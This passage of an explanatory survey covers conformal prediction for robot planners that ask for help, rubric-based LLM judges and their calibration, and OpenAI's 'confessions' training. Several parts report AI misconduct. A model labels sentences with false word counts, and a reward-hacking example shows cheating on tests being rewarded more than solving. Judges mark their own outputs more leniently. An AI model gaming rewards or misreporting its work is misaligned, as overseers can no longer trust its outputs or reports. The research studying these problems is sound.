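A shortened output can also serve as a draft for the model to complete. Rubin-Toles and colleagues gave filtered mathematics arguments back to GPT and asked it to fill in what was missing. Its error rate was 28% when it answered from scratch, 26% when it completed arguments filtered claim by claim, and 10% when it completed arguments filtered for coherence at a 95% target. The conformal guarantee covers the filtered argument but not the steps the model adds, so the completed answer needs its own check.

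## A robot planner that asks for help when unsure

When a set contains several candidates, someone has to choose among them. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot planner, KnowNo, that asks a person to choose when several candidates remain and acts by itself when only one does.

One of their examples is a kitchen robot with the instruction "place the bowl in the microwave" and two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. KnowNo chooses each step as follows:

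1. A language model reads the instruction and a list of the objects in view, then writes four different next steps.
2. The program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", and shuffles the order.
3. The model picks the correct option by its letter. Its probabilities for the five letters serve as scores.
4. KnowNo keeps every option whose probability reaches a threshold.
5. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, a person picks the right one, or stops the robot if it isn't there.

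Suppose the model gives the plastic bowl 55% and the metal bowl 30%. With a threshold of 20%, both bowls remain as options, so the robot asks for help. With a threshold of 40%, only the plastic bowl remains, so the robot picks it up without asking.

Conformal prediction sets the threshold using a calibration set of 400 past scenarios in which someone has labelled the correct option. Ren and colleagues wanted the target success rate to hold for 99% of the calibration sets they might have collected. To guarantee 85% success at that level with 400 scenarios, the planner must be calibrated for about 89%.

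Scoring single letters avoids the problem that longer texts have lower probabilities. When Ren and colleagues scored whole sentences instead, the robot asked for help on every task with a vague quantity, such as "a few blocks". When they scored letters, with the same 85% target, it asked for help on 79% of those tasks.

### Instructions that several actions would satisfy

In the kitchen scenarios, a user who says "Bring me a cola" will accept either Coke or Pepsi, but a user who says "Put the Coke in the drawer" has one of two drawers in mind. Both instructions leave two options open, and the wording alone doesn't show whether the user cares which one the robot chooses.

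The basic method assumes that each scenario has exactly one correct option, which leads to needless questions about the cola. The five probabilities must add up to 100%, so Coke and Pepsi can't both get more than 50%, even if the model's confidence that either would do is 100%. Calibration can make this worse. If the model gives Coke 70% and Pepsi 25%, and the labeled answer is Pepsi, the task gets a score of 25% in the calibration set even though the model's first choice was fine. Enough such scores lower the threshold, and the robot asks more questions on every kind of task.

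For tasks with several acceptable options, Ren and colleagues instead record the highest score among them, which is 70% in this example. The guarantee is then that the set contains the acceptable option with the highest score. In one scenario, the instruction was "Bring me something to drink", and the counter held a RedBull, a Pepsi and a bottled tea, all of them acceptable. KnowNo kept only the tea in its set, so it didn't need to ask for help.

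This change makes needless questions rarer but doesn't eliminate them. If Coke and Pepsi each get 45%, both pass a threshold of 20%, and the robot asks which one to bring, even if either would satisfy the request. KnowNo counts the options that pass the threshold but doesn't check whether all of them are acceptable.

KnowNo can also fail to ask when it should. Given "Put the soda in the drawer", it kept only the option of putting the Coke in the top drawer. That was what the user wanted, but Ren and colleagues attribute the choice to the model's bias towards top drawers. If the user had meant the middle drawer, the robot would have used the wrong one without asking.

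### A guarantee for the whole plan

If each step of a five-step plan has a 90% guarantee, the plan may have only a 50% chance of success, because in the worst case the five 10% error rates add up. If the errors are independent, the chance is 0.9⁵, or 59%. A 98% guarantee for each step would guarantee 90% overall, but the robot would have to keep more options and ask more questions. The steps also aren't exchangeable, since what the robot sees at one step depends on what it did before.

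Ren and colleagues therefore treat a whole plan as a single calibration case. Someone labels the correct option at every step, and the plan's score is the lowest probability that the model gave to any of them:

plan score = min over steps t of P( correct option at step t )

Here are three invented plans:

| Plan | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Plan score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
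| A | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.34 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.34 |
| C | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.91 | 0.12 |

With 99 calibration plans and a 90% target, the threshold is the tenth-lowest plan score. A new plan of the same kind has a 90% chance of scoring at least that high. If the threshold is 0.30, the planner keeps the correct option at every step of plans A and B but drops it at step 4 of plan C.

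The robot can't compute a new plan's score, because it has no access to the correct options or the later steps. But it can apply the same threshold at each step as it comes, because the lowest number in a list is at least 0.30 exactly when every number in the list is. The 90% then applies to all five sets together.

The calibration plans assume that all the earlier steps went right. A new plan meets this condition as long as every set so far has contained the correct option, because the robot then either takes that option or gets it from the person. The plan fails at the first set without the correct option, and the guarantee already limits how often that happens.

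When steps have several acceptable options, a task can have several valid plans. Ren and colleagues calibrate on only one of them, the plan that takes the highest-scoring acceptable option at each step. The person has to follow the same plan, so the robot lists its options in order of score and asks the person to choose the first acceptable one. If the person picks a different acceptable option, the guarantee no longer covers the rest of the plan.

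### Success rates and the amount of help

Ren and colleagues compared KnowNo with two simpler planners. "Simple Set" adds options, most probable first, until their total probability reaches a chosen level, and "No Help" always takes the most probable option. They tested all three on real robots. In one experiment, an arm sorted three toy foods by a person's tastes, but the instructions gave only some of those tastes. In the other, a mobile robot did one-step kitchen tasks. They tuned Simple Set to match KnowNo's rate of correct plans, so the fair comparison between those two is how much help each asked for.

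| Task and target | Planner | Correct plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting, 75% | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| | Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| | No Help | 41% | 38% | never |
| Kitchen, 85% | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| | Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| | No Help | 62% | 51% | never |

KnowNo met its targets for correct plans with fewer questions than Simple Set, but it still asked at least one question in 92% of the 50 sorting trials. In simulation, with an 85% target and 200 trials per setting, it came closer to the target overall than the other planners. It asked for help on 18% of tasks with unusual names for objects and on 69% of those with vague directions such as "next to".

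A worse model makes the robot ask for help more often instead of failing more often. With GPT-3.5, which tended to favour options D and E regardless of their content, 87% of the kitchen plans were still correct, but the robot asked for help on 86% of tasks.

The guarantee covers the choice of action but not its execution. In the kitchen, the robot succeeded in carrying out its chosen action about 86% of the time, which explains nearly all of the gap between the rate of correct plans (87%) and the rate of completed tasks (76%). The guarantee also assumes that the list of objects is complete and that the person answers correctly. The kitchen robot asked for help on two thirds of tasks, so a person who answered wrongly one time in ten could lower the rate of correct plans by up to 7 percentage points.

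As with any conformal method, a threshold set in one kitchen may not give the intended coverage in a workshop. Campos and colleagues describe a limit on how far coverage can fall when the cases change, but using it requires knowing how much the new cases differ from the original ones.

### Asking the right questions

A robot that asks about everything will almost always succeed, so a success rate that includes help can be high even when the robot is bad at judging when to ask. *Introspective Planning* (Liang, Zhang and Fernández Fisac, 2024) measures two errors separately. A robot *over-asks* when it asks about a clear instruction, and *oversteps* when it acts without asking and is wrong. The paper's planner retrieves worked explanations of similar past tasks and has the model reason about the new task before it scores the options. The table shows results with GPT-4 Turbo on 200 kitchen tasks,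 with an 85% target for the two planners that use a conformal threshold.

| Planner | Success, with help | Asked | Asked, if the task was clear | Wrong, if it didn't ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 84.5% | 77.5% | 51.3% | 35.3% |
| Introspective, with threshold | 87.5% | 63.0% | 6.4% | 21.6% |
| Introspective, no threshold | 96.5% | 67.5% | 0.0% | 3.8% |

KnowNo came very close to its target, but it asked for help on half of the clear tasks and was wrong in over a third of the cases where it acted alone. The guarantee doesn't limit that error rate, which matters most to an owner who leaves the robot unsupervised. The planner with no threshold and no guarantee got the best results. Liang and colleagues note that their threshold treats the options as mutually exclusive. They tried a version that allows several correct options, but it kept too many options.

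Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues (2025), in *AmbiK*, ran an independent test with 1,000 pairs of kitchen instructions. Each pair has a clear version ("pour it into a ceramic mug") and an ambiguous one ("pour it into a mug"). They expect a good robot to ask only when the ambiguity is about preferences, as it is in 42% of the pairs. It should use common sense to settle the rest, such as whether to wash the vegetables for a salad.

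With GPT-3.5, KnowNo performed much as published on its original tasks, with 79% success and help on 80% of tasks. On the new instructions, KnowNo and two other conformal planners typically asked for help either always or never. Having the model label its own choice "certain" or "uncertain" identified the user's intention more accurately in most cases. The four models in this test were old and the calibration set had only 100 examples, so newer planners may do better. But a threshold can't produce useful questions when clear and ambiguous instructions get similar scores.

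### Unclear requests and missing abilities

More than one option can remain because the request is unclear or because the model doesn't know what to do. Asking the user helps in the first case but may be useless in the second. In *Towards Reliable LLM-based Robot Planning via Combined Uncertainty Estimation*, Yin, Bai and colleagues (2025) separately estimate whether the request is clear, whether the task resembles familiar ones, and how likely the plan is to succeed. On KnowNo's kitchen tasks, their combined score had a rank correlation of 0.45 with success, compared with 0.34 for the probability of KnowNo's top option. Much of the gain came from assessing clarity, since just asking a model whether the instruction was ambiguous gave 0.43. The combined score isn't a calibrated probability, and it needs new training data for each set of tasks. In unfamiliar environments the estimated uncertainty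 stays high, which is safe but leads to many requests for help.

Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, had software agents report doubt about the request separately from confidence in their next action, and ask for clarification when the doubt reached 0.5. Half of the requests lacked a detail. On household tasks in a text game, GPT-5.1 asked for clarification on 48% of the incomplete requests, and 94% of its questions were justified. On shopping tasks, it asked on only 10% of them, and 27% of its questions were justified. The difference may arise because "put a mug somewhere" is obviously incomplete, while a request for a shirt looks normal even if it omits the colour. For most of the five models, reporting the two separately improved decisions about when to ask, but GPT-5.1 was still far too confident in its actions.

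Some robots can't do what the user wants, even when the request is clear. In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026), a robot samples ten possible movements, predicts the result of each, and has a model compare descriptions of those results with the instruction. "None of the above" is also an option. If only one option passes the threshold and it is a movement, the robot performs it. If several options pass, it asks the user. If only "none of the above" passes, it asks a person to guide the arm and learns from the correction. This training changes the robot's movements, so the threshold then needs recalibrating.

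Yuan and colleagues also reverse KnowNo's treatment of acceptable alternatives. They record the lowest score among the acceptable options, so the guarantee is that the set contains all of them. This stops the robot from guessing which drawer the user meant, but it would make the robot ask about the cola every time. In tests on real robots, their method reached its 85% target and asked fewer needless questions than the other methods, though each test set had only 40 cases.

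### Formal plans and fewer questions for people

A longer mission can require several tasks in a particular order. *Conformal Temporal Logic Planning using Large Language Models* (Wang, Tong and colleagues, 2023) expresses such missions in linear temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "eventually" and "until". A conventional planner works out the order of the tasks, a language model chooses the actions for each, and conformal prediction controls the error rate for the mission.

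Users rarely write temporal logic, so Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ConformalNL2LTL*, applied the method to the translation. "Pick up the red box and place it in storage" becomes

◇( red box picked up ∧ ◇( in storage ∧ box put down ) ),

where ◇ means "eventually" and ∧ means "and". A model builds the formula one symbol at a time, and conformal prediction gives a set of candidates for each symbol. If several remain, a second model produces its own set, and the user has to choose only if the two sets share more than one candidate. In one comparison, the second model cut the share of formulas that needed the user's help from 36.5% to 4%. The guarantee is that the formula means the same as the instruction, and any equivalent formula counts as correct. It doesn't cover the robot's execution of the plan. The method also did well on instructions unlike the calibration ones, although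 the guarantee doesn't apply to them.

A model that answers in place of the person can be wrong, however. In *DROM* (2026), a robot sends unclear requests to a larger language model. The robot forwarded 520 of 750 requests, and the larger model classified 75% of them correctly. It misclassified the other 131, or 17% of all requests, so a guarantee that assumes correct answers would not hold. *CoFineLLM* (2025) reduces the need for help by training the planning model to produce smaller sets of options, which more often contain only one.

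## Marking an output against a rubric, criterion by criterion

A robot planner chooses among a few short options, and a person can usually tell at a glance which ones are acceptable. But a research plan or an essay has to meet many requirements, some of which are not stated in the request. A *rubric* lists these requirements as criteria, so that a person or a *judge* (a language model that marks outputs) can consider each one separately.

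Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, used a language model to extract research goals and rubrics from published papers. One goal is to design a system that improves the documentation language models read before they use software tools. Many different plans could meet this goal, and "a good plan" is too vague a standard to mark against, so the rubric lists ten criteria instead. The first five restate parts of the goal, for example that the system must be fully automated and must keep the documentation up to date as the tools change. The other five cover requirements the goal doesn't state, such as a rule for when to stop revising and the ability to work with different language models.

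Machine-learning experts approved 84% of the extracted rubrics. Approval shows that a criterion belongs in a rubric, but not that the rubric is complete. A plan could meet all ten criteria and still have a fault that none of them covers.

### From ten criteria to one output

Let p₁ to p₁₀ be the probabilities that an output meets each of ten criteria. The probability that it meets all of them has a lower and an upper limit:

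1 − Σ (1 − pᵢ) ≤ P( all criteria met ) ≤ the smallest pᵢ.

If a plan has a 95% probability of meeting each of ten criteria, the probability that it meets all ten is between 50% and 95%. Suppose there are 100 plans, and five of them fail each criterion. If the same five plans fail every criterion, the other 95 meet all ten. If no plan fails more than one criterion, 50 plans fail and only 50 meet all ten. If the criteria are independent, the probability is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

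Failures often cluster, because a model that misunderstands a request will miss several requirements at once, and this pushes the probability of meeting every criterion above 60%. But criteria can also conflict, which can push it below 60%. For example, the detail that makes a plan specific can also make it expensive. The separate figures don't show which effect is stronger, so someone has to count how many outputs in a sample meet every criterion.

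The average share of criteria met is 95% in all three cases. Goel and colleagues use this share to score a plan, which works well for training a model or comparing two systems. It would be misleading as a confidence that a plan meets every criterion, because the average can be 95% even when half the plans miss a requirement. If the criteria are independent, each must have about a 99.5% chance of being met for the output to have a 95% chance of meeting them all.

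An incomplete rubric lowers the figure further. If all the criteria are necessary, then

P( acceptable ) = P( all criteria met ) × P( acceptable | all criteria met ).

With 60% for the first term and 90% for the second, the output has a 54% chance of being acceptable.

A judge's confidence in its verdict is a different quantity from the probability that the output meets the criterion. If a judge is 90% sure that an output fails a criterion, the probability to use in the formula is 10%. Most studies of judges measure confidence in the verdict.

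### A rubric written from tool documentation

LeVine, Evers and colleagues (2026), in *RubricRefine*, used rubrics to check programs before running them. The programs call *tools*, functions for actions such as booking a hotel, so running a faulty program may have effects that nobody can undo. Many faults produce no error message. In one example, a program passed "-pool" as a preference, which was meant to exclude hotels with a pool. The tool doesn't support this, but the program would still have run to the end.

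The method works as follows:

1. A language model reads the task and the tools' documentation, then writes a rubric for that task. The checks cover which tools the program calls, how it calls them, where the values it passes come from, and the form of the final output.
2. The model writes a program.
3. The same model, with a different prompt, marks each check as a pass or a fail, gives the program a score from 1 to 10 and suggests repairs.
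4. The model revises the program and marks it again against the same rubric.
5. The loop stops when a program scores 10, after two rounds in a row without a higher score, or after five rounds. The program with the best score then runs once.

The prompt caps the score the model can give a program at 4 if a required tool call is missing and at 7 if any critical check fails, so the score isn't the share of checks passed.

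On M3ToolEval, a collection of tasks that need several tools, the method raised the average success rate of seven models from 62% to 86%. One general rubric for all the tasks gave 78%. Running each program and fixing it after error messages gave only 74%, because many faulty programs produced no error message.

To test calibration, LeVine and colleagues divided the score by its maximum and treated the result as the probability that the program would return the right answer. They recorded scored attempts, which they call trajectories, from three of the models:

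| Model | Trajectories | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 240 | 0.796 | 0.106 |
| GPT-4.1 | 240 | 0.764 | 0.115 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 580 | 0.795 | 0.165 |

These scores rank programs far better than the coding agents' reviews of their own patches did, though the tasks are also much smaller. The two GPT models are surprisingly well calibrated, even though the scoring rules don't tie a 7 to a 70% chance of success.

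Gemma's scores were poorly calibrated in the middle of the scale. This hardly affects the method, which depends only on whether programs that score 10 are ready to run. Of Gemma's 580 attempts, 329 scored 10, and 87% of those were correct. Without any checking, 50% of Gemma's programs succeeded. Read literally, a score of 10 means certainty, so it was 13 percentage points too high, but it was still a useful signal to stop.

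The 87% is partly due to the repairs. When Gemma marked separately sampled programs that had not gone through repair, its AUROC fell to 0.700. The highest-scoring of five such programs succeeded 50% of the time, no better than the first one. A score of 10 is therefore weaker evidence that a program will succeed when the program comes from another source.

When Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked programs by GPT-4.1, the success rate was 86.1%, compared with 85.2% when GPT-4.1 marked them itself. This suggests that GPT-4.1 was not simply favoring its own work.

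The rubric depends entirely on the documentation, so LeVine and colleagues damaged the documentation in two ways and measured GPT-4o's success rate:

| Documentation | Without a rubric | With RubricRefine |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 71% | 83% |
| Last 75% of each description removed | 35% | 56% |
| Names of all parameters replaced | 60% | 42% |

Text missing from the documentation hurt both methods, but RubricRefine stayed well ahead. When the documentation had wrong parameter names, RubricRefine did worse than using no rubric. The model copied the wrong names into its criteria and then "repaired" correct programs to match them. A high score is evidence that the program agrees with the documentation, so it's unreliable when the documentation is wrong.

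### Two studies of graders that disagree

Researchers can check whether a program deserved a high score by running it. For essays and exam answers, they usually compare a judge's marks with human graders' marks.

Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?*, had seven open models mark students' answers to science questions, giving a yes or no on one criterion at a time. They compared three measures of confidence: a number from 1 to 10 that the model stated, rescaled to 0 to 1; the share of five repeated verdicts that agreed; and the probability the model assigned to the word "yes" or "no". Stated confidence was the best calibrated on all three collections. For the four large models, its average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.142, compared with 0.221 for repeated verdicts and 0.242 for token probabilities. For the three small models, stated confidence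 had an ECE of 0.197.

The next table gives the averages for the large models. The last column is the Brier score of a constant forecast equal to the share of correct verdicts.

| Collection | Correct verdicts | AUROC, stated | AUROC, token | Brier score, stated | Brier score, constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem (long chemistry answers) | 74% | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.209 | 0.191 |
| SciEntsBank (short science answers) | 78% | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.183 | 0.170 |
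| Beetle (short electronics answers) | 74% | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.213 | 0.195 |

The best-calibrated measure was still worse than the constant forecast on all three collections. It gave some information about which verdicts were wrong, but most of the values were too high. Across stated confidence and token probabilities, 86% of the values were above 0.8, while only about three quarters of the verdicts were correct. With the best model and collection, a school that accepted only high-confidence verdicts to keep the error rate at 5% could accept about one verdict in five.

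Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026) found stated confidence to be useless in *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*. They had three commercial models mark psychology assignments, 761 in total, from three British universities. The models gave both their marks and their confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. The table covers 153 of the assignments, which each model marked with 27 different prompts.

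| Model | Mean confidence | Standard deviation | Most common value | Correlation with size of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 60.1 | 5.4 | 62 (56% of answers) | 0.00 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.9 | 3.0 | 85 (47%) | +0.05 |
| GPT-5.4 | 76.5 | 3.1 | 78 (39%) | +0.11 |

Each model stated nearly the same confidence every time. Useful confidence would fall as error rose, but none of the three correlations between them was meaningfully negative, and GPT-5.4 was slightly more confident when its mark was further from the human mark.

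The tasks explain part of the difference between the studies. When a judge decides whether a student mentioned a particular chemical effect, whether it finds the relevant sentence gives it some basis for being more or less sure. A mark for a whole essay combines many judgements, and nearly every essay is strong in some respects and weak in others.

The outcome measures also differ. A yes-or-no verdict is right or wrong, so 80% confidence in it has a clear meaning. It's unclear what 80% confidence in a mark of 64 means, since the prompt didn't define how close a mark has to be to count as correct. The human marks are also uncertain. In earlier studies of degree-level marking that Corsi and colleagues cite, the correlation between two human markers was often between 0.47 and 0.93. Some of the differences counted as model errors may therefore be mistakes by the human markers, which no model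 could anticipate.

The two studies also used different kinds of models. The first used open models of 4 to 120 billion parameters, and the second used commercial models from three companies. No experiment has tested the same models on both tasks, so nobody knows how much each difference matters.

The results are also closer than they look, because a model can have a low ECE even if it always states the same confidence. If the large models in the first study had stated 85% for every verdict, their ECE would have been between 0.07 and 0.12, lower than it actually was. Their AUROC of 0.61 to 0.64 is better evidence that their confidence contained information, but it is still weak.

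A model given a rubric doesn't necessarily return a verdict on each criterion. In the university study, the models returned a single mark even when the prompt told them to consider the criteria one at a time. Adding the full rubric to the prompt didn't make any model's marks significantly more accurate, and it increased Gemini's average error by 1.3 marks.

Errors add up quickly even when a judge marks each criterion separately. If the judge gets each criterion right 75% of the time and its errors are independent, it marks every item on a ten-criterion rubric correctly for only about 6% of outputs.

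### Criteria on which confidence fails

Averages over a whole rubric can hide criteria on which a judge's confidence is uninformative. In *VERDI*, Qi, Dantsev and Sun (2026) tested single criteria at the job-search company Indeed, where a judge checks text that another model wrote about jobs and candidates. They compared token probabilities and stated confidence with a score based on the judge's written reasoning. The score depends on whether the intermediate conclusions agree with the verdict, how evenly the evidence is split, and whether the quotations appear in the source. The table shows, as an AUROC, how well each measure separated GPT-4.1-mini's right verdicts from its wrong ones.

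| Criterion | Token probability | Stated confidence | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attribution is present | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| The attribution is accurate | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| Job details are accurate | 0.71 | not reported | 0.92 |
| The skills are relevant | 0.84 | 0.61 | 0.88 |
| The text doesn't overpromise | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.46 |

The reasoning score did best on criteria that the judge checks against a document, where a mistaken verdict often contradicts something earlier in the reasoning. Overpromising is a matter of tone, so the judge has less evidence to cite, and the score was no better than guessing on that criterion. The figures in the first and last rows are rough because the judge made only about 6 errors on the first criterion and 19 on the last.

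Token probabilities can also be a poor guide to whether a verdict is right. When GPT-4.1-mini returned its verdicts in a fixed data format, at least 99% of the probabilities on three public collections were above 0.999, too similar to rank the verdicts usefully. With three smaller Qwen models, wrong verdicts tended to have higher probabilities than right ones.

On three of the factual criteria, the reasoning score could help decide which verdicts a person should review. With GPT-5.4-mini as the judge, reviewing the 18% to 23% of verdicts with the lowest confidence would have caught 71% to 88% of the errors. Qi and colleagues chose the cut-offs that worked best on these results, so performance on new data would probably be somewhat worse.

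*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) covers a wider range of outputs, including essays, chatbot replies and medical advice. It tests Jev, a model that gives a probability for each permitted mark and writes no reasoning. On six of seven collections with graded scales, Jev's confidence separated right marks from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.57 to 0.70. On the seventh, which contains essays by learners of English, the AUROC was 0.49.

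Different marking conventions may explain the failure on the essays. Human raters gave 36% of their marks at the top two levels, while Jev and three language-model judges gave at most 4%. A judge that reads the scale more strictly than the raters can be sure an essay deserves a 3 and still disagree with them. This explanation is tentative, because Perplexity's Decider, a model of the same type as Jev, used the same written criteria and matched the raters' labels about as often as the raters matched one another.

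In two further collections, each criterion was marked either met or not met. Jev's probability that an output met a criterion separated met from unmet criteria with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.86, and its ECE was between 0.06 and 0.10. These figures aren't comparable with the 0.57 to 0.70 above, because a judge that gets most verdicts right will separate met from unmet criteria well even if its probabilities don't distinguish its right verdicts from its wrong ones. But the formula for a whole output uses the probability that each criterion is met, so criteria of this type are the most promising for combining.

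The problem is worse when there is no reference answer. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that Jev was about as accurate as a stronger judge (94.7% against 94.4%) when its confidence was at least 90%. But on prose without a reference, all the language-model judges in the study were close to guessing and still confident.

### Judges that mark their own outputs

A judge may also mark some outputs more leniently than others. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had 12 models mark their own and one another's outputs. They measured how often each judge marked a criterion as met when the output had failed it, then divided the rate for the judge's own outputs by the rate for outputs from unrelated models. A ratio above 1 indicates self-preference.

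Their most realistic test used HealthBench, a collection of 5,000 medical conversations with 48,562 criteria. There was no answer key, so a majority vote of five judges from different model families served as the reference. Adjusted for each judge's general leniency, GPT-5's scores for its own outputs were about 4.6 points too high out of 100, and those of the small model Gemma 3 4B were 10.9 points too high. Either margin could change the ranking of closely matched models. The two Llama and two Claude models didn't show this bias; they wrongly passed their own outputs no more often than they wrongly passed outputs from unrelated models.

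GPT-5's ratio on HealthBench was 1.54. A pass is therefore weaker evidence when a judge marks its own work. If the weaker checker in the opening section's example passed 31% of its own unacceptable outputs instead of 20%, a pass would justify 57% confidence instead of 67%. Error rates measured on other models' outputs would not show this difference.

Clear criteria don't prevent the bias. Pombal and colleagues turned the unit tests for programming problems into criteria and had the judges decide from the code whether a program would pass each one. GPT-5 was right about 97% of the time, but it was 20 times as likely to miss a failure in its own programs as in those of unrelated models. A strong model's mistakes are probably harder to spot, which could explain some of the gap. Among outputs of similar difficulty, the ratio was still between 7 and 15 in three of the four difficulty bands.

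On HealthBench, the bias was stronger for criteria that describe a fault than for those that describe a merit, and stronger for communication and emergency referrals than for following instructions. On a test of simple instructions, a majority vote of five judges reduced the bias but didn't remove it.

### Why agreement among judges is weak evidence

A majority vote corrects errors only if the judges make different ones. Suppose three judges each mark a yes-or-no criterion correctly 90% of the time. The table shows how often all three agree, and how often they are right when they agree.

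| How the errors fall | All three agree | Right when they agree |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 73% | 99.9% |
| Half of each judge's errors shared by all three | 86% | 94% |
| All errors shared | 100% | 90% |

The judges agree most often in the case where their agreement is worth least, just as ten programs with the same bug agree perfectly.

In practice, language-model judges share many of their errors. Rao and Callison-Burch took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of the seven collections with graded scales, 84 in all, and checked how three language-model judges had marked the same items. The judges gave the same wrong mark as Jev in 242 of 252 verdicts, or 96%. If the errors were independent, the figure would have been about 50%. Larger models from the same three companies repeated 95% of Jev's errors. On all seven collections, the judges agreed with one another more than with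 the human labels. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the judges scored 0.66 with one another and 0.31 with the labels for HelpSteer2, a set of assistant replies.

The psychology assignments show the same pattern. On 63.4% of assignments, all three models marked higher than the human or all three marked lower, compared with the 18.8% that Corsi and colleagues would have expected if the models' errors were independent. The models marked failing and barely passing work about 12 marks too high and first-class work about 12 too low. Having the same model mark an assignment again didn't help either, because it usually gave the same degree class. Over five markings, Claude and Gemini put at least 98% of assignments in the same class every time, and GPT-5.4 did so for 87%.

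Some of this agreement may reflect mistakes in the human labels. If a human marker was too harsh, three accurate models would all appear too generous. In collections with several human raters, 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors were on items where the raters disagreed, so some of its marks may have been defensible. But a user who wants to predict the marks human graders will give still gains little from a second or third judge.

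Shared errors limit how much combining judges can improve accuracy. In Rao and Callison-Burch's tests, the median of several judges' marks was never significantly more accurate than the best single judge. They also tried keeping Jev's confident marks and sending the rest to a language-model judge. This often cut the cost by more than half, but with the cheaper judges it improved accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge, even when they chose the confidence cut-off on the same data.

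### Dropping the criteria on which judges disagree

Agreement may be more useful for finding badly written criteria than for confirming verdicts. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CalibratedRubric*, had several judges mark a set of outputs and gave each criterion the score

(a + 1) / (n + 2),

where n is the number of outputs and a is the number on which all the judges agreed. With ten outputs, a criterion scores 0.83 if the judges agreed on nine of them and 0.75 if they agreed on eight. The strictest version of the method keeps only criteria that score at least 0.80, then takes a majority vote on each.

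Requiring complete agreement on every output would be too strict. If three judges are each right 90% of the time and err independently, the chance that they all agree on 15 outputs in a row is 0.73¹⁵, or less than 1%, so nearly all criteria would fail, including clear ones.

On JudgmentBench, a collection of legal tasks marked by humans, the filter raised agreement between the majority vote and the human marks from 0.604 to 0.743, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On two sets of financial tasks, agreement rose from about 0.85 to 0.97 and from 0.88 to 0.97, but the reference marks came from a language model. The filter also removed more than half of the criteria in both of these sets.

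The filter was less good at identifying the criteria on which judges and people differ. On the legal tasks, a criterion's score correlated at only 0.13 with how well the judges matched the human marks on it, compared with nearly 0.6 on the financial tasks. The judges also remained too generous, marking 56% to 63% of the legal criteria as met, while people marked 47%. A filter based on disagreement can't detect leniency that all the judges share. It also needs at least three judges, because with two, complete agreement is the same as pairwise agreement.

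Dropping a criterion doesn't remove the requirement behind it. Suppose judges disagree about whether some legal advice deals with the client's main risk, and the filter removes that criterion. The remaining marks will be more reliable, but the client still needs the advice to deal with the risk. If the filter drops two of ten independent criteria that each have a 95% chance of being met, the chance of meeting every criterion on the list rises from 60% to 66%, although the output hasn't changed. It is safer to use the score to send disputed criteria to a person, who can mark or rewrite them.

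Rewriting a criterion can help: at Indeed, splitting the question of whether skills were relevant into smaller checks raised the judge's accuracy from 79% to 89%. But clearer wording and closer agreement don't establish that a criterion measures the intended quality. *Autorubric* (2026), which describes the software Rao and Callison-Burch used for their judges, lists this as an open problem.

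## Models reporting which instructions they failed to follow

Instead of using a separate judge and rubric, a user can have the model that wrote an answer list the requirements and report which ones it failed. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment in which Manas Joglekar and colleagues trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to do this. After the model has answered, a further instruction asks for a *confession*, a report with three parts:

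1. a list of the instructions, constraints and aims that the answer should have met, including unstated ones
2. a verdict on whether the answer met each one, with reasons
3. any uncertainties, ambiguities or difficult judgement calls

In one example, a user asked for a letter from a famous chef about trying a new sport, with sentences alternating between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, even where the count was wrong. In its confession, the model reported that it had followed the instruction to describe the sport but not the one about word counts, and mentioned the false labels.

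### Why the report has its own reward

The training used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce the kinds of responses that earn a high reward. The reward for an answer combines correctness, style, helpfulness, safety and other qualities. In *reward hacking*, a model learns to earn this reward without doing the task, as with the false word counts. A separate judging model scores confessions only on how complete and accurate they are, and that score doesn't affect the reward for the answer.

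A hypothetical example shows why separating the rewards matters. Suppose the model earns one point for its answer by using a hack, and another if the judge accepts its report. The judge accepts an honest admission 90% of the time and a false denial 50% of the time. With separate rewards, the model keeps the first point either way, so it averages 1.9 points if it admits the hack and 1.5 if it denies it. If an admission cancelled the first point, the model would average only 0.9 points for admitting the hack, and training would favour denial.

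In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that honesty is usually the easiest way to earn the second reward. On a hard programming problem, a model might have a 10% chance of solving it and a 50% chance of fooling the tests, so cheating is more likely to be rewarded. Admitting it afterwards is easy, because the model can point to the code that cheats and the judge can check it.

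OpenAI tested this idea by training both the answers and the confessions against a judge that was bad at counting words. As training went on, the judge missed more of the failures in the answers, but the share of failing answers that the model confessed to rose to nearly 100%.

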